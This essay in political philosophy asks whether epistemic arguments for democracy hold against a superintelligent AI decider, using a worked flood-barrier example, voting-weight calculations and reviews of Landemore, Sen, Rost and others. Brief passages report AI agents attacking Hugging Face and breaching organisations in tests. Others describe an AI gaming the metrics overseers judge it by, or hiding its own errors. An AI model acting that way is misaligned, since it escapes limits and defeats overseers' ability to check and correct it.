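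Economists have designed charges that remove the incentive to lie. Anyone whose claim changes the decision pays the net loss this causes the others, calculated from the others' claims. The fisher who lied would pay $30,000 (the hotel owner's $50,000 minus the other fisher's $20,000) to avoid a $20,000 loss. But if both fishers claim $40,000, each pays only $10,000 to avoid that loss. The scheme therefore fails when people collude, and most towns would balk at charging fishers for objecting to a barrier.

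The AI might instead estimate people's losses without asking. House prices around the harbour show how much buyers value it, and the boats' accounts show what a lost day costs. But prices also depend on wealth, and a poorer person who would pay only $100 to keep a footpath may need it more than a richer person who would pay $1,000. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that models predict unusual preferences less accurately, and that privacy law can prevent anyone from pooling the data.

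Privacy also affects the quality of the decision. A resident who sleeps in a shed by the harbour might not want the AI to know, but she could vote against the harbour mouth without giving a reason. Although her vote would carry little weight, it would be the only input to reflect the shed, because nobody else would have mentioned it.

Dewey's wearer, however, has already worn the shoe, while nobody in the town has lived with the new barrier. Until it is built, residents can only predict its effects, and an AI that has studied barriers in fifty other towns may predict them better. The residents' advantage is greatest after the barrier opens, when Anderson's feedback becomes useful. The AI could collect that feedback through a complaints line without waiting for an election.

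### Aims that people have not formed yet

Some residents have never considered whether the town should remain a fishing port. The barrier makes them consider it, and their answer doesn't yet exist in any record, price or survey. Wihbey (2024) observes in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that AI systems learn from data about the human past, whereas democratic life often depends on drawing out what people have not yet expressed.

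The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) goes further in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, claiming that AI can never take over democratic decisions, however much it improves. He allows that algorithms are useful for handling large amounts of data and for measuring preferences and the effects of policies, but says they can solve only problems that somebody has already defined. In politics the aims are often contested or vague, and people have to work out what the problem is.

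Part of his case is out of date. He describes AI as following "if… then" rules and a logic of zeros and ones that can't cope with ambiguity, and he contrasts it with a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures. Today's language models routinely handle vague requests and conflicting considerations. They can also suggest that a town is asking the wrong question, for instance that its argument about the barrier is really about the future of fishing.

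A better part of his argument doesn't depend on what machines can do. Innerarity thinks there are still political decisions to make when people have learned everything they can, consulted every expert, and still find it unclear what to do. More intelligence may not help at that point. This is a reason for the town to make the choice, because the town will have to live with it. It isn't a reason to think that voters will choose more accurately, because if the evidence leaves the matter open, the majority has no better evidence than the AI. Innerarity accepts something like this, since he says that democracy usually decides better than its rivals but ultimately owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation. *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview from UOC, a Catalan university, reports that he has since criticised the idea of a "democracy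 of recommendations", which rests on the claim that AI would govern better than the ballot box and public debate.

An AI could help residents form their aims by talking with them, or it might predict what they would decide after a long public debate. The prediction would be enough if the debate reached the same result regardless of who spoke first. But if the AI simulated the debate a thousand times, and the town chose to remain a port in half of the simulations and to give up fishing in the other half, the residents would have no settled aim for the AI to discover, and somebody would have to choose. If the AI guides the conversation, it will also influence the aims it is supposed to serve, and experiments have shown that AI can change people's minds about policy.

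Fabienne Peter raises a related problem in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. She argues that the usual account of epistemic democracy focuses so much on correct answers that it tends to treat anyone who still disagrees as mistaken, when the disagreement may be shedding light on an issue that people don't yet understand well. If the fishers keep objecting after the AI has explained its plan, they may have misunderstood it, or they may be working out what they want the town to be.

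### When people disagree about what counts as better

People who have formed their aims may still disagree, and then they don't share the value function that Hong and Page's theorem requires. A critic of Landemore argued in 2014 that this undermines her case for deliberation in the real world.

Suppose somebody proposes a third plan, a barrier at the harbour mouth with a wide gate for boats. Everyone agrees on how many homes each plan protects and how many fishing days would be lost each year. They disagree about how many protected homes a fishing day is worth. The shopkeeper says one and a fisher says eight. To score a plan, each person multiplies the fishing days lost by their own figure and subtracts the result from the number of homes protected.

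| Plan | Homes protected | Fishing days lost | Shopkeeper's score | Fisher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 800 | 10 | 790 | 720 |
| Harbour mouth | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 520 |
| Harbour mouth with wide gate | 950 | 25 | 925 | 750 |

If the two start from the bridge, both agree to move to the wide gate. The shopkeeper then wants to drop the gate, but the fisher refuses. If they start from the harbour mouth without a gate, the fisher proposes adding one and the shopkeeper refuses. Where deliberation stops depends on where it began, and it stops sooner than it would if they judged the options on the same scale.

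The critic concludes that this gives experts an advantage, because a group that stops early depends more on the quality of its first proposals. A superintelligent decider would have an even greater advantage, because it would probably think of the wide gate at once. If it had to please everyone, it could propose the gate before anyone became attached to another plan.

Landemore suggested in conversation with the critic that a divided group could vote for a provisional plan, or a provisional scale, and continue deliberating. The critic replied that a wrong provisional choice might lead the group permanently away from the best plan, and that tracking all the other paths it could have taken would take too much time. This objection holds for a town meeting, but an AI could explore all the paths and report where each one led.

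The AI still couldn't determine which plan was best. The critic's other objection is that Landemore doesn't adequately explain whose scale decides what counts as a better decision. If we each use our own scale, her argument will persuade only those who expect the group's choices to reflect theirs. Some comparisons avoid this problem. The wide gate is better than the bridge for both the shopkeeper and the fisher, so we can rule out the bridge without settling their disagreement. But they disagree about whether to have a gate because they value fishing differently, not because either has made a mistake.

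Hayek noticed the same gap in the planner's knowledge when he described the economic problem as one of serving ends "whose relative importance only" the members of society know. A superintelligent decider might know more about tides than anybody and still need the residents of a fishing town to tell it how much fishing matters to them.

The AI wouldn't need a precise answer. The harbour mouth without a gate is best if a day of fishing is worth less than about 1.4 homes, the wide gate is best between 1.4 and 10, and the bridge is best above 10. Suppose five residents give weights of 1, 1, 2, 8 and 12. If the AI uses the average, 4.8, it will choose the wide gate. But the last resident prefers the bridge, and he can get it by claiming a weight of 40, which raises the average to 10.4. If the AI uses the middle answer, 2, he can't gain by exaggerating, because any answer above 2 leaves the middle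 one at 2.

In this case, a poll can give the AI the scale it needs without tempting anyone to exaggerate. The residents would choose the aim and the AI would work out how to achieve it, much as Christiano proposed for citizens and experts. A large random sample would probably give nearly the same median answer as the whole town, so the AI's need for information isn't a reason to poll everyone.

Other disagreements are about moral questions rather than weights. Two people can agree on all the medical facts about abortion and still disagree about whether a fetus has rights, and neither a sensor nor a survey can settle who is right. Landemore applies her argument to questions that people can check against reality with their senses, which excludes this one.

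Even for flood barriers, the middle answer works only because the town is weighing just two things against each other. Suppose residents also care about the beach and the cost, and three equal groups form. The first group ranks the bridge first, then the wide gate, then the plain harbour mouth. The second ranks the wide gate first, then the plain harbour mouth, then the bridge. The third ranks the plain harbour mouth first, then the bridge, then the wide gate. Two thirds of the town then prefer the bridge to the wide gate, two thirds prefer the wide gate to the plain harbour mouth, and two thirds prefer the plain harbour mouth to the bridge. Condorcet discovered this paradox too. If the town votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, an AI that chose the order of the votes could get a majority for any of the three.

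## Does doubt about the AI's reliability restore the case for a vote?

An AI that knew everything the residents know, and what they want, could still misjudge where to put the flood barrier. The voting weights were calculated as if the AI's competence were known. Nobody would know a real superintelligent decider's competence exactly, and a small doubt about it changes the weights a great deal.

Suppose an AI is normally right 99.9% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that it has misunderstood the question and will give the wrong answer. The chance that it is right is then 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.949, and its log-odds weight falls from 6.91 to 2.92. If 15 independent citizens, each right 55% of the time, all vote against the AI, they should now prevail, whereas it would take 35 without this doubt.

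The table gives the number of such citizens needed at several levels of doubt.

| Chance that the AI has misunderstood the question | Citizens needed if it normally errs once in 1,000 | Citizens needed if it normally errs once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 35 |
| 1% | 23 | 23 |
| 5% | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 11 | 11 |

Once the doubt reaches 1%, making the AI a thousand times more accurate in normal conditions does not change the number of citizens needed, but reducing the doubt would.

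But these citizens are assumed to be independent. If shared evidence limits the crowd to 90% accuracy, its weight is at most 2.20, still less than the AI's 2.92 after allowing for doubt. The crowd should prevail only if doubt about the AI exceeds about 10%, roughly the crowd's own error rate. And if there is a 5% chance that something has misled the whole electorate, even a unanimous vote of millions has a weight of no more than 2.94, almost the same as the AI's.

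An AI and an electorate this evenly matched can still check each other. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree about 90% of the time, and when they agree they will be wrong in about 3 cases in 1,000. When they disagree, each is about equally likely to be right. A government could act on the decisions where they agree and review the others.

There are grounds for some doubt. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, found that the company's AI agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. These incidents show that developers can fail to foresee what their systems will do, but we need a record of an AI's decisions to judge how often it would choose the wrong policy.

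### How long a record must be

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the standard calculation. If an AI makes no mistakes in n checked decisions, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 29 flawless decisions to support a competence of 0.90, 299 to support 0.99 and 2,995 to support 0.999. An AI with an error rate of one in a thousand would get through 2,995 decisions without a mistake only 5% of the time, and a worse AI would do so less often.

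Statisticians call this shortcut the Rule of Three because, after n decisions without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. It would therefore take about three million flawless decisions to support an error rate of one in a million. A single mistake raises the number of decisions needed to support 99.9% reliability from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

A council that made 100 decisions a year would need thirty years to collect 3,000, and its AI would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. Under *R-BED*'s default rules, a major change to a model invalidates any evidence that depends critically on that model, so the council would have to start collecting again after each such change.

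The calculation also assumes that the checked decisions are independent and resemble the ones the AI will face in use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. It starts from a method that statisticians also use to estimate how many animal species remain undiscovered. If six kinds of mistake each appear exactly once in 1,000 tests, the method estimates a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the next test will reveal a new kind.

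Testers who check results as they go and stop once satisfied will stop too early more often than an ordinary 95% guarantee allows. Li and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid whenever testing stops. They tried it on records of AI agents writing software. But their method needs a person, or a cheaper automatic check that people correct, to determine whether each result was a failure.

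### Which political decisions can be checked

To judge whether a political decision was right, we need to see what happened, agree on what counts as success, and know what the alternative would have led to. Suppose the town builds its barrier at the bridge and the streets stay dry for twenty years. The AI may have chosen well, or there may have been no very high tide. If water comes up through the old drain, the plan had a fault, but a barrier at the harbour mouth might have done worse. Residents who value fishing most may call either barrier a failure.

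Few large political decisions are likely to meet all these conditions, and those that do are unlikely to be typical. Governments can more easily check an AI's forecasts, such as next year's unemployment rate, or its predictions about policies that they can try in some places and not others. If a government introduced a reading programme in 50 schools chosen at random from 100, it could see whether the AI had correctly predicted the effect. Thousands of such trials would make a respectable record, but only on policies that governments can test on a small scale. That record would be little help in judging the AI's advice on whether to sign a defence treaty, because a country can't try a treaty in only some of its towns.

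We could have strong evidence that an AI accurately predicts the results of school programmes and almost none about its judgment on the decisions that matter most. A 5% doubt about its reliability may be too high for school programmes and too low for those decisions.

### Setting weights from a short record

Berend and Kontorovich study how to weight judges whose competence we can only estimate from past decisions. They show that no rule is best for every true level of competence. The obvious rule is to put the share of past decisions that a judge got right into the log-odds formula. Under this rule, an AI that has been right five times out of five has a share of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so no number of citizens could outvote it.

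A more cautious rule gives each judge a weight equal to the share of past decisions the judge got right, minus one half. The AI's weight then can't exceed 0.5, and a citizen who has been right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.05. Eleven such citizens voting together outvote the AI, even if it has a flawless record of a million decisions. Berend and Kontorovich acknowledge that this rule can't make full use of one highly competent judge. In their simulations with five judges, the cautious rule beat the log-odds rule when records were very short. The log-odds rule overtook it after about 13 checked decisions per judge in one experiment and about 60 in another.

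There is a provably best rule if we can say beforehand how likely each level of competence is. If we treat all levels as equally likely, a judge who got k of m decisions right has this weight:

ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

This is the log-odds of the judge getting the next decision right. The table compares it with the weight an AI would have at the lowest competence its record supports. In both cases the citizens are independent, have a competence of 0.55 and all vote against the AI.

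| Checked decisions, all correct | Competence supported at 95% confidence | Citizens needed at that competence | Citizens needed under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.90 | 11 | 17 |
| 299 | 0.99 | 23 | 29 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 35 | 40 |

Using the lower numbers, which assume the worst about the AI, makes us too ready to overrule it, and that is not cautious if the voters are less reliable. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a similar problem with a medical test. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms, 3 in 13,000, gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. An estimate based on expert opinion and everything known about the test gave 5.3%, so assuming the worst about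 the test understated her chance of being ill.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that starting assumptions matter most when no error has yet occurred. Another common "neutral" assumption, that very high and very low competence are more likely than middling competence, raises the number of citizens needed after 29 flawless decisions from 17 to 21. We can't tell from a short record which assumption is right.

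We have even less evidence of voters' reliability than of the AI's. It would take several hundred votes, each checked for correctness, to distinguish a citizen who votes correctly 55% of the time from one who tosses a coin, and nobody can collect those votes in a secret ballot. We could score the electorate as a whole, but only on the few decisions whose outcomes can be checked. We therefore can't infer from doubt about the AI how much weight to give the voters.

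### Mistakes that repeat

A long track record may be weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than it seems, because the AI may make the same mistake every time a certain kind of question comes up. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models that were more than 99.9% accurate on school arithmetic problems whose numbers could be varied. Their failures were concentrated on a small set of inputs.

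Suppose a town has checked 3,000 of the AI's decisions, but they fall into only 30 kinds, with 100 of each, and the AI gets either every decision of a given kind right or every one wrong. A flawless record then amounts to about 30 independent checks. It supports a competence of about 0.90 on a new kind of decision, rather than the 0.999 that 3,000 independent checks would support.

One AI can also repeat its mistake in many places. If 1,000 towns ask the same AI whether to build their barriers from a new type of steel, and it misjudges the steel, all 1,000 barriers will be faulty. If each town's voters decide instead, independently of the other towns and with a 90% chance of being right, about 100 barriers will be faulty, and it is practically impossible that all of them will be. But if the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging the steel, the expected number of faulty barriers is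 one. Even with the 5% doubt, it is about 51, half as many as with the voters.

Repeating the same decision across towns therefore doesn't lower the AI's average accuracy, but it makes many bad decisions happen together. That matters if a country could cope with 100 faulty barriers but not with 1,000. When the decision is wrong, it also leaves no towns with sound barriers for the others to learn from.

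An AI that nobody has changed may also give the same wrong answer every decade, whereas an electorate gains and loses voters, and a new majority can reverse an old policy. But electorates can persist in a mistake too. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a national referendum in 1959 and accepted them only in 1971. If the refusal was a mistake, as nearly everyone now thinks, an all-male electorate had kept making it for generations, and the people best placed to object had no vote. The 1,000 towns are also unlikely to err independently if their voters hear the same advertisements for the steel.

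Developers could correct an AI much faster than an electorate changes, and one correction would fix its advice to every town. But somebody must first notice the mistake and be able to act on it. If the superintelligent AI itself decides whether it has made a mistake, the flaw that caused the mistake may also cause it to report that there was none.

### Noticing harm after a decision

People who are poor at choosing policies can still be good at noticing when one has hurt them. Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61 while the government left faulty policies in place for three years, with no opposition parties or free press to criticise them. India's last famine was in 1943, four years before independence.

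Few of the voters who helped prevent famines would have known how to run a food programme. They only needed to know that people were hungry, because a government facing an election had a strong reason to respond. Wealth doesn't explain the pattern. Sen points out that some of the poorest democracies, such as India in 1973 and Botswana in the early 1980s, fed their people through severe droughts.

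Sen compares human governments, and a superintelligent decider might spot a failed harvest in satellite images before any newspaper did. It would still depend partly on what people told it, which could be false, as when local officials in China sent planners inflated harvest figures. Famine is also an unusually favourable case for Sen's argument, and he acknowledges that it is the easiest to analyse. Hunger is obvious and governments know how to relieve it, whereas a pension fund that will run out in thirty years is harder to notice because it has not hurt anyone yet.

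How much a government should rely on complaints depends on how often they are mistaken. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. People complain about 80% of the bad decisions and 10% of the good ones, which gives 40 justified complaints and 95 unjustified ones. If the government reversed every decision that drew a complaint, it would end up with 105 bad decisions instead of 50. If it investigated each complaint and always found the truth, it would end up with 10.

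If people complained about only 1% of the good decisions, automatic reversal would work quite well, leaving about 20 bad decisions. Complaints about hunger may be this reliable, since people rarely believe they are starving when they aren't. But if the AI got only one decision in 1,000 wrong, and people still complained about 10% of the good ones, fewer than one complaint in a hundred would be justified, because, as with Casey's test, a single complaint is weaker evidence when the problem is rarer.

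Elizabeth Anderson's argument that democracies learn from feedback supports this use of citizens' judgment better than it supports letting them make the original choice. People can report harm without voting, but a vote also lets them remove a decider that ignores their reports. An AI that wanted to prevent harm and believed what people told it wouldn't need that threat, but if we doubt the AI, we can't be sure that it would do either. This doubt is therefore a reason to let citizens halt or replace the AI, which they could do without voting on each of its policies.

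### Should the AI's judgment replace one's own?

Individuals face a similar choice when an AI gives them advice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers two answers. One, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, is that the advice of a reliably better AI should replace a person's own reasons entirely. The argument for it is that if the AI's track record shows it is usually right when you are wrong, mixing in your own reasons will only make you less accurate. The same reasoning supports letting the better of two judges decide.

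Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which a person adds the AI's advice to their other reasons. He thinks that replacement is especially risky with AI, because its success can make people assume that it has already considered whatever they know. People also find it harder to notice when an AI is unreliable, since it may show no hesitation and its reasoning is often hidden. His rule is to defer to an AI that has proved itself superior, except in these cases:

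- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has independent evidence that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Since the rule is otherwise to defer, Lange's view and Preemptionism recommend the same thing in ordinary cases. Log-odds weights explain why. A person who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, which is too small to change the decision when the AI's weight is 2.92. A shopkeeper who is 99% sure that the bridge plan would flood the streets, because she has seen water come up from the drain, has a weight of 4.60 and should prevail. Better still, as Lange suggests, she could tell the AI what she saw and ask again.

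Weighing all the evidence is the better principle, but people may apply it badly. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people who could overrule an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone. Lange admits that his account is hard to follow in practice. Following it requires knowing where others have tested the AI and whether its errors recur, and nobody has that record for most political decisions. He thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference, although some that read medical images come close.

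His rule also concerns what one person should believe. If every citizen sensibly deferred to a well-tested AI before voting, the vote could no longer serve as a check on it.

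## Do these arguments presuppose knowers within the human range, and what can their defenders reply?

Epistemic democrats compared citizens with philosopher-kings, dictators and panels of experts, all of them human. But an argument about people need not depend on human limits, so we need to find the steps that would fail if one decision-maker were far more able than any person.

The theorems' definitions of voters and solvers fit machines as well as people. The jury theorem describes a voter only by a probability of being right, and Hong and Page's model describes a solver only by a rule for moving from one solution to another.

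Landemore's thesis also covers machines, since it favours democracy over any non-democratic procedure. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argues in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* that the thesis is too strong even against human rivals. Five million voters may do better than two, but it doesn't follow that 200 million do better than five million. An epistocrat could accept Hong and Page's theorem and still exclude the least informed 5% of voters.

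Landemore's reasons and examples concern knowers within the human range. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft, Landemore and Sakai (2024) describe parliamentary committees in Brussels in which 45 citizens chosen by lottery sit with 15 members of parliament. For all but the least predictable issues, this is a larger share of lay people than is best in their models. They presume that citizens need to outnumber the experts to feel confident enough to treat them as peers. Three citizens to one politician may be enough for that, but citizens would not be the peers of a superintelligent decider, however many there were.

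### Must governors and governed think alike?

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, an April 2026 preprint, Tony Rost claims that Landemore assumes that the people whose diversity helps the group share a cognitive architecture. He gives the claim one sentence and cites no passage in which she relies on that assumption.

This reading of Hong and Page is nearly backwards. Their problem solvers help one another because they search differently, so a machine that thought nothing like a person might help people more than another person would. The difference would be a handicap only when people had to judge the AI's proposals, because they might not recognise the good ones.

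Rost also claims more broadly that theories of government assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens could accept, and citizens can't accept reasons they can't understand. Philip Pettit thinks that people are free only if they can contest what the powerful do, which requires being able to tell when a decision is arbitrary. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, but people can only know whether it does by judging its record.

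Rost uses central banks to show what parity makes possible. A bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its leaders and governments can replace them, so one check can fail while the others hold. Rost argues that under a superintelligent authority all these checks would fail together, because each depends on someone being able to judge how well the authority is doing.

That is persuasive, but "parity" overstates what the checks require. Though most voters couldn't follow a central bank's models today, it is enough that some independent economists can and that everybody notices when prices double. Checking a result often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who can't follow a chess program's moves can still see that it has won. So where results are visible, citizens could hold an AI to account without being its equals.

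Rost partly agrees, since he suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But he warns that an AI that models society much better than its overseers do could influence the measures they use to judge it. For example, if a government judged a hospital AI on waiting times, the AI could shorten them by changing who gets on the waiting list, and the overseers might need its help to notice.

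Rost acknowledges that his conclusion may look predetermined, because he applies tests from democratic theory to something he defines as beyond citizens' understanding. He replies that existing institutions, such as central banks and sentencing algorithms, get varied results on the same tests. This reply is fair, but most of his tests concern whether people can understand, contest or remove an authority, and an authority could fail all of these and still make excellent decisions.

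### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl made a well-known modern case against rule by a wiser few, whom he called guardians. According to Rost, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence.

A superintelligent decider might satisfy the demand for knowledge, so that part of the case rests on human limits. The demand for virtue doesn't, because a ruler who knows more doesn't necessarily want better things. An AI would have no relatives to favor, but it might have aims that its developers never intended. People no wiser than before would also have to identify the competent guardian, and they might not be able to tell a brilliant AI from a merely persuasive one.

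Dahl also presumed that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless there is a compelling case otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the guardian, and a very capable AI might meet it on particular questions, such as whether a resident's house is likely to flood.

He had another reason that doesn't depend on how good the guardian is. He thought people can learn to act as morally responsible adults by governing themselves, a benefit that even a perfect guardian couldn't give them. But this benefit gives no reason to expect better decisions, so an epistemic democrat can't use it to show that the many are wiser than the machine.

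### Problems that nobody foresees

Landemore's strongest reply to epistocrats, whom she debated in *Debating Democracy* (2021, with Brennan), starts from our ignorance of the future. Any group we select today will sooner or later face a problem that calls for someone we left out. Since we can't tell who that will be, she concludes that we should include everyone.

Suppose a ruling council lacks a viewpoint it needs in one decision out of 100. The chance that it gets through 300 decisions without this happening is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so if it makes 100 decisions a year, it will probably make a mistake of this kind within three years. If a superintelligent decider needs a viewpoint it can't obtain in only one decision out of 100,000, it would take 300,000 decisions, or 3,000 years, for such a mistake to become equally likely. The AI will still miss somebody's voice "in time", but that is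 a much weaker reason to give everybody a vote now.

Not knowing which problem will come next is a good reason to distrust specialists. A country that might face an epidemic, a bank failure or a drought shouldn't let an epidemiologist run everything. But that uncertainty is hardly a reason to distrust a decider that would handle all of these problems better than the specialists, and a superintelligent decider by definition outperforms them in most fields.

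A problem can also be unpredictable in itself, when knowing how well one solution works doesn't help us predict how well a similar one would. Landemore and Sakai, who study this kind of unpredictability, screened 2,662 publications that cited Hong and Page's work for papers that repeated or analysed the model. In all eight papers that simulated it, counting the original, varied teams beat the best individual performers on the least predictable problems. As the problems became more predictable, the teams' advantage shrank or reversed.

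The eight papers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five build on the same simulation program and two more come from the same pair of researchers. One of those two includes a version of the model in which the best performers won even on unpredictable problems. Still, the result makes sense, since nobody can be an expert on a problem without patterns.

Landemore and Sakai compare politics to a cave that is darker in some places than others, with darkness standing for unpredictability. They argue that citizens should decide the least predictable questions, experts the most predictable, and mixed groups those in between. To classify real policy areas, they use an index of how often newspapers mention uncertainty in connection with each one. Health care scores 132, taxes 111 and monetary policy 96, so they suggest leaving health care to democratic decision-making and monetary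 policy to experts.

They admit that this is a crude measure of predictability. It tracks how often journalists write about uncertainty, and it ranks national security as the second most predictable of eleven areas, which is hard to believe. Even a perfect measure would have to specify who is predicting. If an AI could foresee the effects of a health reform much better than any economist, health care would become one of the more predictable areas. On Landemore and Sakai's own division of labour, a better predictor should therefore take over some of the questions that they now give to citizens.

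Their test of real expertise has the same implication. They adopt Grim and colleagues' view that a skill counts as expertise only if it carries over to related problems. They complain that people pay asset managers 1% or 2% of their wealth for talking well and being good at mathematics, although there is no evidence that either talent helps the managers beat a simple index fund in the long run. A superintelligent decider would pass this test because its skills would carry over.

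However, Landemore and Sakai say that the skill must *demonstrably* carry over. A defender could therefore treat a supposedly superintelligent AI like an asset manager until it had a good record on many different kinds of policy. This reply is strong for now, because such a record would be hard to collect. But it rests on doubt about the AI, so each success would weaken the reply.

A defender might also reply that some things are unpredictable at any level of intelligence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists chaos and turbulence among the obstacles to governing with AI. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. But this limit applies to citizens too, so it gives them no advantage. In Hong and Page's model, varied teams win on patternless problems because they try more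 solutions and can see at once which is best. If nobody can foresee what a policy will do, nobody can tell which policy is best until somebody has tried it, and an AI could run trials too.

Landemore's argument works best against a body whose members are fixed before the problems are known. An AI could decide whom to consult after a problem comes up, and it could let anyone raise matters it hadn't asked about.

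### What Landemore has written about AI

In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Landemore (2023) discusses the fear that AI will concentrate power in technology companies and replace human decision-makers. She replies that societies still have the capacity and the responsibility to shape how AI develops. If people can still control AI, they can refuse to let it rule them, but it doesn't follow that they would make better decisions than AI would.

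Landemore is mostly hopeful about AI. She thinks it could make democracy "more inclusive, participatory, and deliberative", even at the global scale. *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?* asks whether AI could help millions of people deliberate well, and her answer is a qualified yes. Her example of what governments have managed without AI is the French Great National Debate of 2019, which tried to involve millions of citizens over two months. *Hélène Landemore*, a biographical note from Talking Points Memo, lists her as an adviser to OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme for finding out what the public thinks AI systems should do. In all of this, AI either helps people deliberate or is the subject of their deliberation, and people still make the decisions.

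AI could remove a practical obstacle to her theory by letting a whole population deliberate together. The theory might then no longer need representatives chosen by lottery.

It is less clear that decisions would improve. Landemore and Sakai's review includes a simulation in which having subgroups search separately and send representatives to a further meeting worked better than having everybody participate directly. In another model, each person added to a group of two to eight often brought a larger benefit than the last, but this happened less often as the groups got larger. So a modest random sample might decide about as well as a whole nation. Landemore treats mass participation as a condition of legitimacy, which is a better reason for wanting it than the quality of decisions.

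The AI helper she hopes for would also be a stronger rival to democracy, because an AI that could follow a whole nation's deliberation could learn from it and then decide alone.

### Recent proposals for public input

Pournaras and colleagues write that people who deliberate and create things together find solutions that generative AI alone would not. They make this claim in a handbook introduction with a single citation, and it concerns today's systems, so it doesn't show whether people would improve on a far better one. Others who want public input have different reasons.

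In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose a tool called an AI Reflector. People write their views privately in their own words, and a language model asks them questions and offers opposing arguments or facts. The model then summarises where the participants agree and why they remain divided. Revel and Pénigaud want citizens to use the summary to understand themselves and one another, and they oppose using it to make binding decisions.

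One of their reasons is that there is no single will of the people for a machine to discover. Suppose four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If we count first choices, A wins with four votes out of seven. If we instead give two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, and neither result better represents what the seven voters want.

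If a question has no correct answer, neither a majority nor an AI can be more accurate than the other. This reply also removes the independent standard of correctness that epistemic democrats need, at least for questions about what people want. It doesn't apply to questions that do have a correct answer, such as whether a flood barrier will keep the streets dry.

Revel and Pénigaud also ask why a sophisticated AI shouldn't replace voting, like the computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, which interviews one person and then decides who will govern. They answer that people can consent only to rules they understand, and everybody understands how to count votes. They add that citizens must share control equally and be able to hold somebody responsible. They also argue that nobody would be in a position to resist the judgment of a "putative superintelligent agent", so deference to it would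 be blind and would undermine people's self-respect.

None of these objections implies that people would decide better than the AI. Some also depend on the faults of current language models. Revel and Pénigaud say these models can't keep to one consistent account of their reasons, but a later system might. The concern about self-respect would remain however good the machine became, but, like concerns about equality and consent, it isn't about accuracy.

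Their tool does have an epistemic purpose, to show citizens what others think. They note that people who meet face to face may agree out of conformity, and that writing alone would reduce this risk, though people might then rely too much on the AI.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask who should choose the values that AI systems are aligned with, or made to follow. Developers could defer to moral experts and their theories, or to the people the systems affect. Steingrüber and Baum call the first approach epistocratic, although the experts they have in mind are human.

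Steingrüber and Baum consider two arguments that asking the public would produce better results. One is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Democrats who say this must explain cases in which people seem to have voted against their own interests, such as Brexit, which Steingrüber and Baum mention. The other argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. They reply that epistocrats could also use the theorem, by holding a vote among moral experts. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but one motive for choosing values democratically is doubt that moral questions have correct answers.

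A superintelligent decider makes that problem worse. If moral questions have correct answers, a far better judge may be more likely to find them, and if they don't, the theorem doesn't apply. A democrat could say that correct answers exist but that nobody could check whether the AI had found them. This reply also relies on doubt about the AI, and it gives no reason to think voters would find the answers either.

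Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in an argument about coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its user if she can switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, but it may if everybody has to shop through it. When nobody can prove that the system's values are correct, the people who chose them need some other justification, which a democratic process might supply.

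They don't think this settles the matter, because the rules of the democratic process would also need a justification, and letting people choose among AIs with different values might prevent coercion without any vote. They favour a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

Competition can't protect people from a superintelligent AI that has the final say. A town gets one flood barrier, and a resident who dislikes the AI's choice can't use a different one. So the argument from coercion gets stronger as an AI gains authority, while the epistemic arguments get weaker as its judgment improves.

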